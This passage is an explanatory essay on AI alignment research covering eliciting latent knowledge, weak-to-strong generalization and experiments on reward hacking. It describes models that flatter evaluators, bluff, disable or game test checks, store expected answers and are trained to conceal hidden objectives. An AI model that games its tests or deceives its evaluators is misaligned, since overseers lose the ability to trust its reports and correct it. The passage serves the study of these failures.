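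*Musings on the Speed Prior* doubts that a preference for fast programs is enough to select the honest translator. A strong enough preference favors a lookup table, which stores an answer for every training case and is useless for new ones. A milder preference can also produce a program that fails on new cases. Suppose a program learns to simulate balls bouncing in a box, and in training the balls hit only their neighbors. The fastest program checks only neighboring balls for collisions, so it fails once the balls start to mix. Developers can avoid this by adding a preference for short programs, but that may favor the simulator again, because the translator may be far longer. The essay leaves open whether penalizing the size of a circuit, which combines speed and length in a fixed way, would balance the two correctly. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* likewise warns that without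 careful adjustment, a speed preference could still favor the simulator.

### Checks on how the reporter behaves

A translator works like a dictionary for one predictor, while a simulator can work with any predictor that produces a video. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. To check, it needs a stored description of the expected predictor, which can be short even when the predictor is huge, just as the Game of Life has only three rules however large the grid is.

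Another check compares answers across many cases. Suppose the vault stops a thief from taking the diamond only 1% of the time, and some innocent-looking pattern of computer activity corrupts the camera 49% of the time, though people don't know this. When the pattern occurs, the diamond looks safe in about half of cases. People think tampering and a successful defense are equally unlikely, so whenever the diamond looks safe, they give each explanation about even odds.

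Averaged over these cases, the simulator gives tampering a probability of about 25% and a safe diamond about 25%, but it almost never reports both. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator gives tampering 49% and a safe diamond 1%, and the two coincide about as often as chance predicts. Developers could treat the near absence of overlap in the simulator's answers as a warning sign.

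A bad reporter could learn to fake the expected pattern, but it would have to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. However, a model of intermediate size might reveal the same errors with much less computation. Christiano and colleagues called this counterexample far from conclusive, and thought that some consistency check might still make honest reporting much less computationally demanding than faking.

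In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for other ideas, which received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. This could favor the translator over the simulator, because if two situations produce the same video but the diamond is missing in one of them, only the translator gives different answers.

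A simulator can vary its answers without using any of the predictor's knowledge. It can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the scenarios a person would consider possible after seeing the video. If a person would put the chance of tampering at 2%, the simulator reports tampering in about 2% of such cases, whether or not any occurred. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, it is still simpler and faster with this trick added.

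Other contestants proposed rewarding the reporter only if its answers were useful to a second AI. A simulator could pass this test by hiding information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

Perhaps the most natural proposal was to train the predictor and the reporter in small steps. Translation might be the simplest policy while the predictor is small, and each later step would need only a small correction to keep the reporter honest. The Alignment Research Center noted that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope about honesty in general. The proposal could fail if the predictor develops a second, quite different way of forecasting. The reporter would need a whole new translation for the new method, even while that method contributes little, and adding a simulator for that part could be easier. The reporter would then translate some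 of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general limit on training by feedback. In their example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Developers can reward correct answers about the measurements, but they have no record of sunshine to check against. When asked about sunshine, an honest AI would give its own best estimate, but an AI could instead give whatever answer the evaluation process would accept. The theorem is that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. It does not give the probability of failure, and it does not rule out methods that depend on an agent's internal workings, such as penalties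 on complexity and computation.

### When the labels are wrong

In all these cases the two reporters fit the training data equally well. Suppose developers collect 100,000 labeled videos. In 100 of them, a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy, and the labelers always mistake the copy for the real diamond. The simulator predicts their "yes" every time, while the translator correctly answers "no" and is marked wrong. The simulator now fits the data better, so training can favor it even if the translator is simpler.

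The mistake has this effect because it is systematic. Random slips would cost both reporters equally.

The simulator's better fit matters less if the translator is much simpler. As with an evaluator's habits in the earlier calculation, one extra rule could cover all 100 errors. Adding a rule to the translator to count glass copies as diamonds might take 200 bits. The translator would then repeat the labelers' mistake about glass but still report the fast thief truthfully. If the simulator is more than 200 bits longer than the original translator, the translator with the added rule has the shorter total description.

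Christiano and colleagues therefore treated labeling errors as the lesser problem. They reasoned that a training method that favored the translator on perfect data would also tolerate some errors. If training needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do little harm. They also suggested ways to reduce errors, such as penalizing an answer only when people are confident it is wrong and having an AI critic point out what labelers may have missed.

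This is less reassuring for models trained on ordinary human ratings, where systematic errors are common. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a preference for simple rules may correct some errors in feedback, as experiments with weak supervisors suggest. But a habit such as agreeing with the user is also simple and explains many ratings, so a model is likely to learn it in training.

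Their remedy is to describe the evaluator in each training prompt and then, when people use the model, to describe an ideal evaluator instead. They tested this on a small language model that judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Models trained without the description wrongly agreed 47.9% of the time, compared with 21.6% for models trained with it and then told that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept its original tendency to agree.

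The method worked less well in a political test. The researchers trained a model on slanted articles, and describing the slant raised its even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions recovered only part of the drop.

Some contestants had proposed a similar remedy for the vault, in which the reporter learns from a series of increasingly careful judges and then answers as a far better judge would. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter might instead learn how each judge's labels were produced, and behave badly when asked about a judge that could never have produced labels. In the addition test, the ideal evaluator was only slightly beyond those in training, and anyone could check the sums. The experiment shows that a model can make some use of a description of its evaluator, but it doesn't test whether the model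 will report something no evaluator could see.

### A reporter that reasons on its own

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a "human simulator" is a problem because the reporter reasons on its own instead of using the predictor's knowledge, not because the system wants to please people, although the name suggests that.

The essay imagines training an AI directly on questions that people can answer, with perfect labels and no predictor. The AI would probably learn to work out the answers, because predicting what people think would require the same reasoning plus the step of attributing it to people. But it would fail on questions far beyond human ability, because training would not have taught it to answer them. Similarly, a reporter that reasons from the vault's video might try its best to be truthful and still miss the fast thief, because the video doesn't show the theft.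 On this view, developers need a reporter with a different structure, and giving it a better goal would not be enough.

If this reading is right, a reporter can fail in the vault without representing anyone's beliefs. "What a person would conclude from the video" and "what the video suggests" give the same answer unless people misread the video, as the labelers do with the glass copy. The essay accepts that the more human biases show in the labels, the more likely the AI is to learn to predict what people think. The argument for a real model of the evaluator therefore depends more on systematic errors than on the two reporters being equally accurate.

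### From the vault to reward on many tasks

The crossover in the vault resembles the one between separate shortcuts and a model of the evaluator, because in both cases the model of the person stays the same size while the alternative keeps growing. In the vault, however, the alternative is the honest translator. The earlier calculation assumed that the network had learned a notion of good work that matched ours, so a 500-bit pointer to it was enough. If the network's concepts differed so much from ours that the pointer took more than 1,000 bits, the evaluator model would be shorter even in the example with 100 tasks and only one evaluator error per task.

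The counterexample depends mainly on the size of the predictor, while the argument about reward depends on the number of tasks. In the vault example, variety means the number of concepts the reporter has to cover. Going from one concept to 20 makes the crossover come earlier, because the translator needs a new definition for each concept and the simulator can keep using the same person. Across real tasks, the judges also differ, and some, such as test suites, have no beliefs to simulate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that everyone shared one model of the world, which makes the simulator look simpler than it would be if it had to imitate many judges.

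The simulator also does much less than a policy that aims at approval, since it doesn't need to want approval or plan how to get it. Christiano and colleagues compared it to a "myopic" player of the training game, which gives the most convincing answer to each question separately. In the vault, the danger comes from combining the simulator with a search for plans that look good. The search can find the tampering, and the simulator will then report that all is well. A policy trained by reward to act as well as answer could do both the searching and the reporting itself.

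## The case that the intended task is at least as easy to learn

"Do what the user asked" is the same rule for medical summaries, code, essays and forecasts. In the earlier calculation, more varied tasks therefore increased the bits needed for shortcuts but not for the intended task. When evaluators made only one error per task, the intended task took slightly fewer bits than modeling the evaluator.

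Task variety alone therefore doesn't make training favor modeling the judge over doing the task, and the task may be easier to learn for other reasons. Pretrained models already have the concepts the task requires. They may learn to follow instructions before they understand their own training. Predicting the judge also takes a reasoning step that doing the task doesn't require.

### Concepts the model already has

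A model that can write complicated code probably also has some notion of whether the code does what the user wanted. Training would then only have to connect that existing notion to the model's output. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives this as the reason to hope that flawed supervision could still bring out good behavior.

Pretraining also gives a model a notion of what people approve of, so this argument may show only that the intended task and winning approval are equally easy to learn. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith estimated that pointing to a concept such as honesty would take at most a million parameters in a model with a trillion, or 0.0001% of them. If the two goals differ by no more than that in the parameters they require, the difference is probably too small to affect which one the model learns.

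A model can also have a concept and fail to apply it. The small model in Harris and colleagues' addition test could presumably add one-digit numbers, yet it wrongly agreed with users 47.4% of the time even before training on the flawed reward.

Some people also expect honesty to be simpler because a deceptive model has to hold one set of beliefs and present another, which people find tiring. In her appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra allowed that this might be enough to favor honesty if it earned almost as much reward as playing the training game. She expected honesty to earn much less, because raters have large blind spots, and noted that people do lie when the reward is large enough, as undercover agents do. Her reply is persuasive for essays and advice, where raters have well-documented biases, but less so for tasks where the evaluator is nearly always right. Cotra also did not estimate the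 difference in reward across a whole training run.

### Which lesson comes first

A model may learn to follow instructions before it is any good at deception. Its early attempts would be clumsy, and evaluators would catch and penalize them. The model might then keep an aversion to deception even after it could get away with it. Similarly, most children who learn not to steal at an age when adults can easily catch them don't look for chances to steal once they grow up.

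The argument is stronger if skill at deception improves only gradually. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.7 on average, a successful deception earns 1, and a detected one earns −1. A policy whose deceptions succeed with probability s earns 2s − 1 on average, so deception earns more than honesty only when s exceeds 0.85. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time earns −0.4, and training will push it away from deception long before it becomes good enough. This protection depends on evaluators catching clumsy attempts and penalizing them heavily. It could also fail if honest work, such as correcting misunderstandings, makes a model better at reading and persuading people, because its first serious attempt at deception might then succeed.

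Cotra replied on Cold Takes that early training would reward many dispositions, such as curiosity, and that nobody can be sure an aversion to tricks would be the one to last. Even if that aversion formed, steady reward for deception would wear it away. She also rejected the comparison with children, because a pretrained model may have been trained on many papers about reward and could start maximizing it almost at once.

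Her point about wearing away has the best support, since Geodesic's simulations showed the same effect whenever a trick earned more than the faithful solution. The claim that a model could start maximizing reward almost immediately is weaker, because knowing about reward doesn't by itself give a model a reason to pursue it.

### The price of an extra step

A policy that aims at approval usually has to work out what the user wants, since evaluators mostly reward that. It must also predict where the evaluator will judge differently. Carlsmith tried to estimate how much a similar kind of extra reasoning would disadvantage schemers. If a network with 1,000 layers performs just under 10,000 sequential steps on each input, using ten of them to decide to play for reward takes about 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith compared this with the 0.0001% of parameters that a simpler goal might save, and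 concluded that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

A percentage of computation isn't directly comparable to a percentage of parameters, so the thousandfold difference matters only if training penalizes the two about equally. Carlsmith called the calculation hazy and said it may not fit models that do such reasoning alongside other work or store its conclusion. He also thought both effects could be negligible compared with others, such as how much room developers give a model to write out its reasoning.

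Some of the extra reasoning also applies only to schemers. A model that aims only for approval doesn't have to work out that reward serves a distant goal, or keep checking whether it could escape human control. It still has to predict the grader, which could take much more than ten steps for an essay. But if a model writes several thousand words of reasoning before it answers, a sentence about the grader adds well under 1% to the length.

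Deception takes extra work. Carlsmith compared an innocent person, who only has to remember what happened on the night of a murder, with the murderer, who has to invent a story about that night and keep the details consistent. A policy that aims at approval has to do this extra work when it makes up a story, but not when it merely sounds more confident than it should. Carlsmith also suggested, without putting much weight on it, that a system focused directly on its task might do it better, as someone who loves stacking bricks may outwork someone who stacks them only for money.

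These added difficulties of modeling the evaluator favor the intended task when both approaches earn equal or nearly equal reward. They are probably too small to offset a substantial reward for exploiting evaluators' mistakes.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Optimists about training also point out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, has repeatedly generalized better than theory led people to expect. For example, very large networks often do better on new examples than smaller ones, though researchers might have expected the large ones to memorize their training data and fail. Cotra replied on Cold Takes that this record shows models doing well at whatever they are scored on in training. A model that learned to please its raters in new situations would also be generalizing well in that sense. Choosing between these readings requires cases where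 the training labels differ from the truth.

Burns and colleagues created such cases in 2023 by having weak models supervise strong ones. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, making mistakes as it did so. They then trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model, or student, could copy its supervisor, errors included, or recover the task that the labels imperfectly described. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct answers, and measured

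share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the larger model achieves with correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Results varied greatly between tasks.

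| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Fell |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Improved little |

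Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, so they were not simply copying them, but they did copy some errors. A student often agreed with its supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

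Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But students much larger than their supervisor repeated more of the errors as training went on. In the preference task, these students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once, as they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also found ways to push students toward the underlying task. One method rewarded a student for confident answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the preference task, students that were first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing ratings, recovered about 10 to 20 percentage points more.

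The students might have done well because their pretraining text already contained the answers. To test this, the researchers used an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate to label pictures for newer networks that had never seen labels. One of these networks reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct labels.

### When the student can predict the mistakes

The language models had learned from human text and had no special practice predicting the errors of smaller networks. Burns and colleagues warned that future models would probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Copying a human supervisor could therefore be much easier than copying a small model, so the results might be too optimistic.

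They tested this by changing the errors. In one experiment, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's verdicts exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the supervisor's errors were just as frequent but random, the student did much better than its labels. In another experiment, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the reward for confidence, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it.

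These results bear on a test Cotra proposed on Cold Takes. She said her views would shift if researchers could repeatedly show that a model had an ability, reward its use, and correctly predict that training would produce some other behavior. The larger students look like such a case, because copying their supervisors would have fitted the labels best and they copied less. But nobody had shown that these students could predict their supervisors' mistakes. When the mistakes became easy to predict, students copied them. This supports Cotra's view that it is brittle to rely on training to fall short in exactly the way that suits people.

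Later theory supports this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which students surpass their teachers when unable to fit the teachers' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, and adds that too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training on biased labels does not lead to the right answer, no matter how much data there is.

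Other papers look for better ways to use weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) considers whether the student already knows the answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student learned from several weak supervisors and usually came to rely most on the best one, without being told which one that was. Variety among evaluators can therefore help a model find the intended task, if they don't all make the same mistakes.

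### Honesty on questions nobody can check

Developers can reward honest answers to questions they can check and hope that the model will be honest about the rest. Skill doesn't always carry over this way. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a signal for truth extends from easy questions to harder ones. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained one probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, and compared it with methods that used no correct answers. A typical test question gave two solutions to a math problem, one right and one wrong.

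The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. An opinion can therefore be easier to pick up than the truth, so confusing "true" with "what someone believes" is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

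The probe trained on number comparisons did better at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored the safe sequence higher than the malicious one in 87% of pairs in a 70-billion-parameter model, but in only 67% in an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on very simple facts can therefore generalize to a very different task, though not reliably. These experiments measured what a model already represents and didn't test whether rewarding honesty changes how it answers.

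*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trained for truthfulness without an answer key by using peer prediction, which rates an answer by how well it helps a judge predict other participants' answers. The judge model had only 135 million parameters, while the participants had 8 billion. The training recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when it was previously trained to deceive. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the method on questions with known answers. A mistake that all the participants share might also help the judge predict their answers.

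A wrong answer to a question that nobody can check may come from ignorance rather than dishonesty. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed the openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, for use as test cases, and argued that none came with strong enough evidence of what the model believed.

### How much a mistake must pay

Whether modeling the judge earns more than doing the task depends on how often the judge errs systematically, how well the model can predict those errors, and how much reward they carry. The average gain per task can be written as

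G = e·q·d − (1 − e)·f·l − k.

Here e is the share of tasks with a systematic error that the model could exploit, q is the chance that the model detects the error, and d is the extra reward for exploiting it. On the other tasks, the model wrongly predicts an error with probability f and loses l in reward each time. The extra reasoning lowers reward by k.

Suppose raters make exploitable errors on 10% of tasks, the model spots half of them, and exploiting each one it spots adds 0.3 to its reward. With f = 0.01, l = 0.5 and k = 0.001, G is about 0.0095, so modeling the judge has a net benefit. Halving the number of errors reduces G to about 0.002, and also halving the model's ability to spot them makes G negative. When G is close to zero, an early advantage for one strategy or a small difference in simplicity could decide which one the model learns. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't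 change G, but more varied judges could lower q, the share of errors the model spots, and more practice at reading judges could raise it.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how much a predictable gap in checking must pay before it changes behavior. In one of their settings, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check. On a buggy program, the bluff "correct" therefore always earns b, while an honest attempt earns p·r on average, where p is the chance that the model finds a failing input. Honesty should survive when

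p·r / b > 1.

Suppose p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8. An attempt then earns 0.7 on average and a bluff earns 0.8. In a group of eight answers with two bluffs, the average reward is 0.725, so each bluff has an advantage of +0.075 and each attempt averages −0.025. Training then favors bluffing, which the model can do without modeling its judge, because answering "correct" every time is enough.

The researchers tested the rule on code, logic puzzles, and math problems where the model could answer "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsing. Just below 1, some models recovered because practice raised p until honest attempts earned more than bluffs. In a control condition, honest verdicts earned reward at random, at the same average rate as at the start, so getting better did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, honesty collapsed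 in every control run, while five of the checked runs stayed honest.

An early phase of training that rewarded only proven answers also helped. On the harder logic puzzles, models that began with this phase stayed at least 67% honest under a later reward that reduced honesty to between 4% and 15% in models that skipped it. This gives some support to the argument from order of learning, though the early phase worked at least partly by making the models better at the honest task, which changed which answer earned more reward. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier puzzles, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, so bluffing had not erased that information from the models.

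Increasing the reward for honest verdicts helps only up to a point. When the ratio reached 3, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. The reward for finding bugs had trained them to report bugs that weren't there.

For the logic puzzles, a checker could confirm either verdict. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers with a valid proof, models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. Tests of code, by contrast, can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A confident tone or a compliment can't change the result of an exact test, and the test can't mistake a failing output for a passing one. But it gives full reward to outputs with faults it doesn't look for, and because it misses the same faults each time, they are easy to predict.

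Suppose a test suite has exploitable gaps on only 2% of tasks, but the model spots 90% of them and each is worth 0.7. With the other numbers unchanged, G is about 0.0067. The suite is wrong a fifth as often as the raters in the earlier example, but the model's incentive to look for the suite's errors is still about 70% as large.

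## Do models learn separate tricks or a general picture of what evaluators like?

A policy that exploits its evaluator's mistakes may have learned each mistake separately, or it may have learned a general picture of the evaluator that lets it predict mistakes it was never rewarded for exploiting. Researchers can test which is true by rewarding a model for exploiting some of an evaluator's biases and then checking whether it also exploits the biases they left out.

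A simple measure of the result is

carry-over = (rise in use of held-out biases) / (rise in use of rewarded biases).

If training raises a model's use of the rewarded biases from 10% to 60%, and its use of the held-out ones from 10% to 15%, the carry-over is 5 percentage points divided by 50, or 10%. Carry-over should be near zero for a model that has learned a list of shortcuts and near 100% for one with a good picture of the evaluator, provided the latter has access to information about the held-out biases.

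### A model that had read about its evaluator

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) met this condition by telling a version of Claude Haiku about the biases in advance. They wanted a model whose hidden aim they already knew, so that four teams could practice uncovering it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B.

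Both teams first trained the model on synthetic documents, as if they were more pretraining text. The documents described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, sports answers that ask for the reader's favorite teams, and health answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor.

Then the teams trained the model to act on this information. Marks and colleagues used example responses followed by reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For each prompt, they collected four answers written with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score and two written without it. Another language model counted the relevant documented biases that each answer used, and this count served as the reward. DPO trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring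 answers to the two lowest. Of the 51 biases in this stage, 46 could earn reward. The researchers held out the other five (Marks and colleagues also held out five) and removed every example in which a held-out bias was relevant or present. In a last stage, they trained the model to hide what it was doing.

The test of the Llama model used 100 prompts for each of ten biases. Five of the biases had been rewarded in training and five had been held out. Each prompt was a request where using the bias would be plainly out of place, such as one for a traditional Caesar dressing. DPO made the model use both the rewarded and the held-out biases more than training on the documents alone had, and the concealment training didn't reduce this. Marks and colleagues' model had also exploited biases that training never rewarded.

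The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it used the rewarded biases more but used the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant and the answer ignored it, and that imitating these examples taught the model to ignore it too. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, and neither answer in such a pair would have used the held-out bias.

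The researchers also tested whether the model responded differently depending on who held a preference. They showed it several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In some versions the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A model that adopts any preference it has just read about would respond equally to all of them. During training, the Haiku model's extra responsiveness to reward models' preferences grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama model's grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence that the policy is specifically about reward models is therefore moderate for Haiku and weak for Llama.

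Five held-out biases is also a small sample. If exploitation rates have a standard deviation of about 30 points across biases, the average over five has a standard error of about 30/√5 ≈ 13 points, no matter how many prompts test each one.

The main limit is that the researchers gave the model its picture of the evaluator. The model had already read about every held-out bias, so it didn't have to infer any of them from an evaluator's verdicts. In terms of the earlier calculation, the documents supplied the 10,000-bit model of the evaluator, and training only had to add the 500-bit pointer. The instruction to maximize the reward model's score also supplied the behavior for training to reinforce. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn such a policy and extend it to biases it was never rewarded for using, but they provide very little evidence about how often ordinary training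 would produce it.

### What models pick up from a flawed judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied carry-over without such documents. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included an answer key, several language-model judges, and graders with deliberately planted mistakes.

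When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the student model trained with that judge memorized the answer for that one question. On training questions, judges accepted their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, or 9% as large. This is close to what we would expect if the students had learned separate shortcuts.

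When a judge rejected answers to a whole kind of question, the effect spread much further. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the Llama model trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had been able to name before, but still named the capitals of present-day countries. To find the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers.

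| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known former-state capitals that Llama refused | Known former-state capitals that Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The trained models distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. One judge rejected 84% of the Llama model's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with this judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. A model with a detailed picture of this judge would have refused far more of the questions about present-day states.

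A rougher picture of the judge could still explain the numbers. On average, answering a question about a former state earns 0.16 and answering one about a present-day state earns 0.54, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. A model that knows only the judge's average verdict on each kind of question therefore does best to refuse every question about former states and answer all the others. The rule "if it's a former state, don't answer" is shorter and produces the same behavior without any picture of a judge.

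Models also generalize preferences about the form of an answer. When a grader rewarded long answers, models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Writing longer answers is a broad shortcut that can earn reward from many judges.

Other experiments suggest that policies find a judge's weaknesses mostly by chance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge one artificial preference at a time, for certain wording, formatting, tone or self-praise. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies took between 68 and 478 training steps to exploit six of eight planted biases of this sort, and never exploited the other two. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge accepted any answer that left out the usual box around the final result. A policy prepared to produce such answers began exploiting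 the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, while an unprepared policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never began exploiting it.

*Checking the Checkers* also describes exploits that carried over from one judge to another. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring produced answers that a separate judge, meant to measure true quality, also overrated. They reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. These policies may have learned something general about judges, but both judges are language models and could also overrate the same cues.

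### When cheating spreads to new tasks

Most experiments on how exploits spread use programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests without doing the work. This is an example of "reward hacking", which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. If a model trained to cheat on one task also cheats on another, it may have learned any of several things.

| What training taught | New task with a familiar loophole | New task with an unfamiliar loophole | Conversation with no score |
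|---|---|---|---|
| A list of tricks | Cheats | Fails to cheat | No change |
| A general habit of cheating | Cheats | Looks for a way to cheat | Little change |
| A self-image as a cheat | Cheats | Looks for a way to cheat | Behaves worse in general |
| A model of the evaluator | Cheats if this evaluator will accept it | Works out what this evaluator will miss | Depends on what the model wants when nobody is scoring |

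Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checked the solution, and let them edit both. They first trained the models on about 15,600 worked examples from an OpenAI model, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating, and then used reinforcement learning to reward passing the check. Afterwards they tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% in one model, and from 3% to 38% in another.

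The method of cheating changed between tasks. On the puzzle, the model that Khalifa and colleagues examined after both stages of training disabled the check, while on HumanEval the cheating solutions stored the expected answers. The researchers conclude that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit rewards and not a particular technique. A habit of doing whatever makes the visible check pass can explain the change of method, whereas learning only the puzzle's trick can't. The model didn't need to infer anything about the evaluator, since the prompt showed what it had to pass. When the researchers penalized cheating on the puzzle more heavily, the second model's cheating rate on HumanEval also fell, from 38% to 15%.

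Yudelson and Ivanov found only partial carry-over in a more varied experiment, described in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many exploitable coding tasks without telling them that the tasks had loopholes. They designed some tasks so that no single memorized trick would work everywhere. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Both models also cheated more on tasks outside training, including a chess contest, and sometimes invented new exploits.

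However, the models missed openings that the researchers thought obvious. They usually stopped after trying the first exploit that came to mind, and they sometimes misjudged what would earn reward. The gains were largest on tasks that resembled the training tasks or made the scoring easy to guess. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive toward reward would have produced fairly even gains on all tasks where reward could be exploited. Their best guess is that the models learned a broad toolkit with a slight preference for using it.

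This is a problem for the argument that variety favors a model of the evaluator, because variety seems to have produced a longer list of tricks here. The researchers suggest that a few repeated tricks might encourage a model to form a single identity as a cheat, while many different tricks encourage separate strategies, though they call this idea somewhat post hoc. However, nearly all the tasks were software engineering, and the training may have been too short or too uniform. The models might also have been unable to explore an unfamiliar task thoroughly, whatever they had learned to aim for.

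Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on some of the same tasks. The model's cheating rate on separate coding problems that could not be solved honestly rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on short writing tasks whose prompts stated a crude grading method, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note. A model that had learned to aim at the grader should find those tasks easy, because the prompt describes the grader. But the model already exploited them often before this training, so there was less room for an increase.

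The researchers also taught versions of the model a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. These versions still learned to cheat at coding, but they cheated on the writing tasks about half as often as the ordinary model after the same training. Rewarding the model for following the rule in conversations during the coding training did not reduce cheating on the code. So both the cheating and the rule against it largely stayed within the kind of task where the model learned them.

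Training can also make a model more willing to use exploits it could already find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that training on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at finding those they could already find when asked to look. This looks more like a habit or a set of tricks than a new understanding of evaluators.

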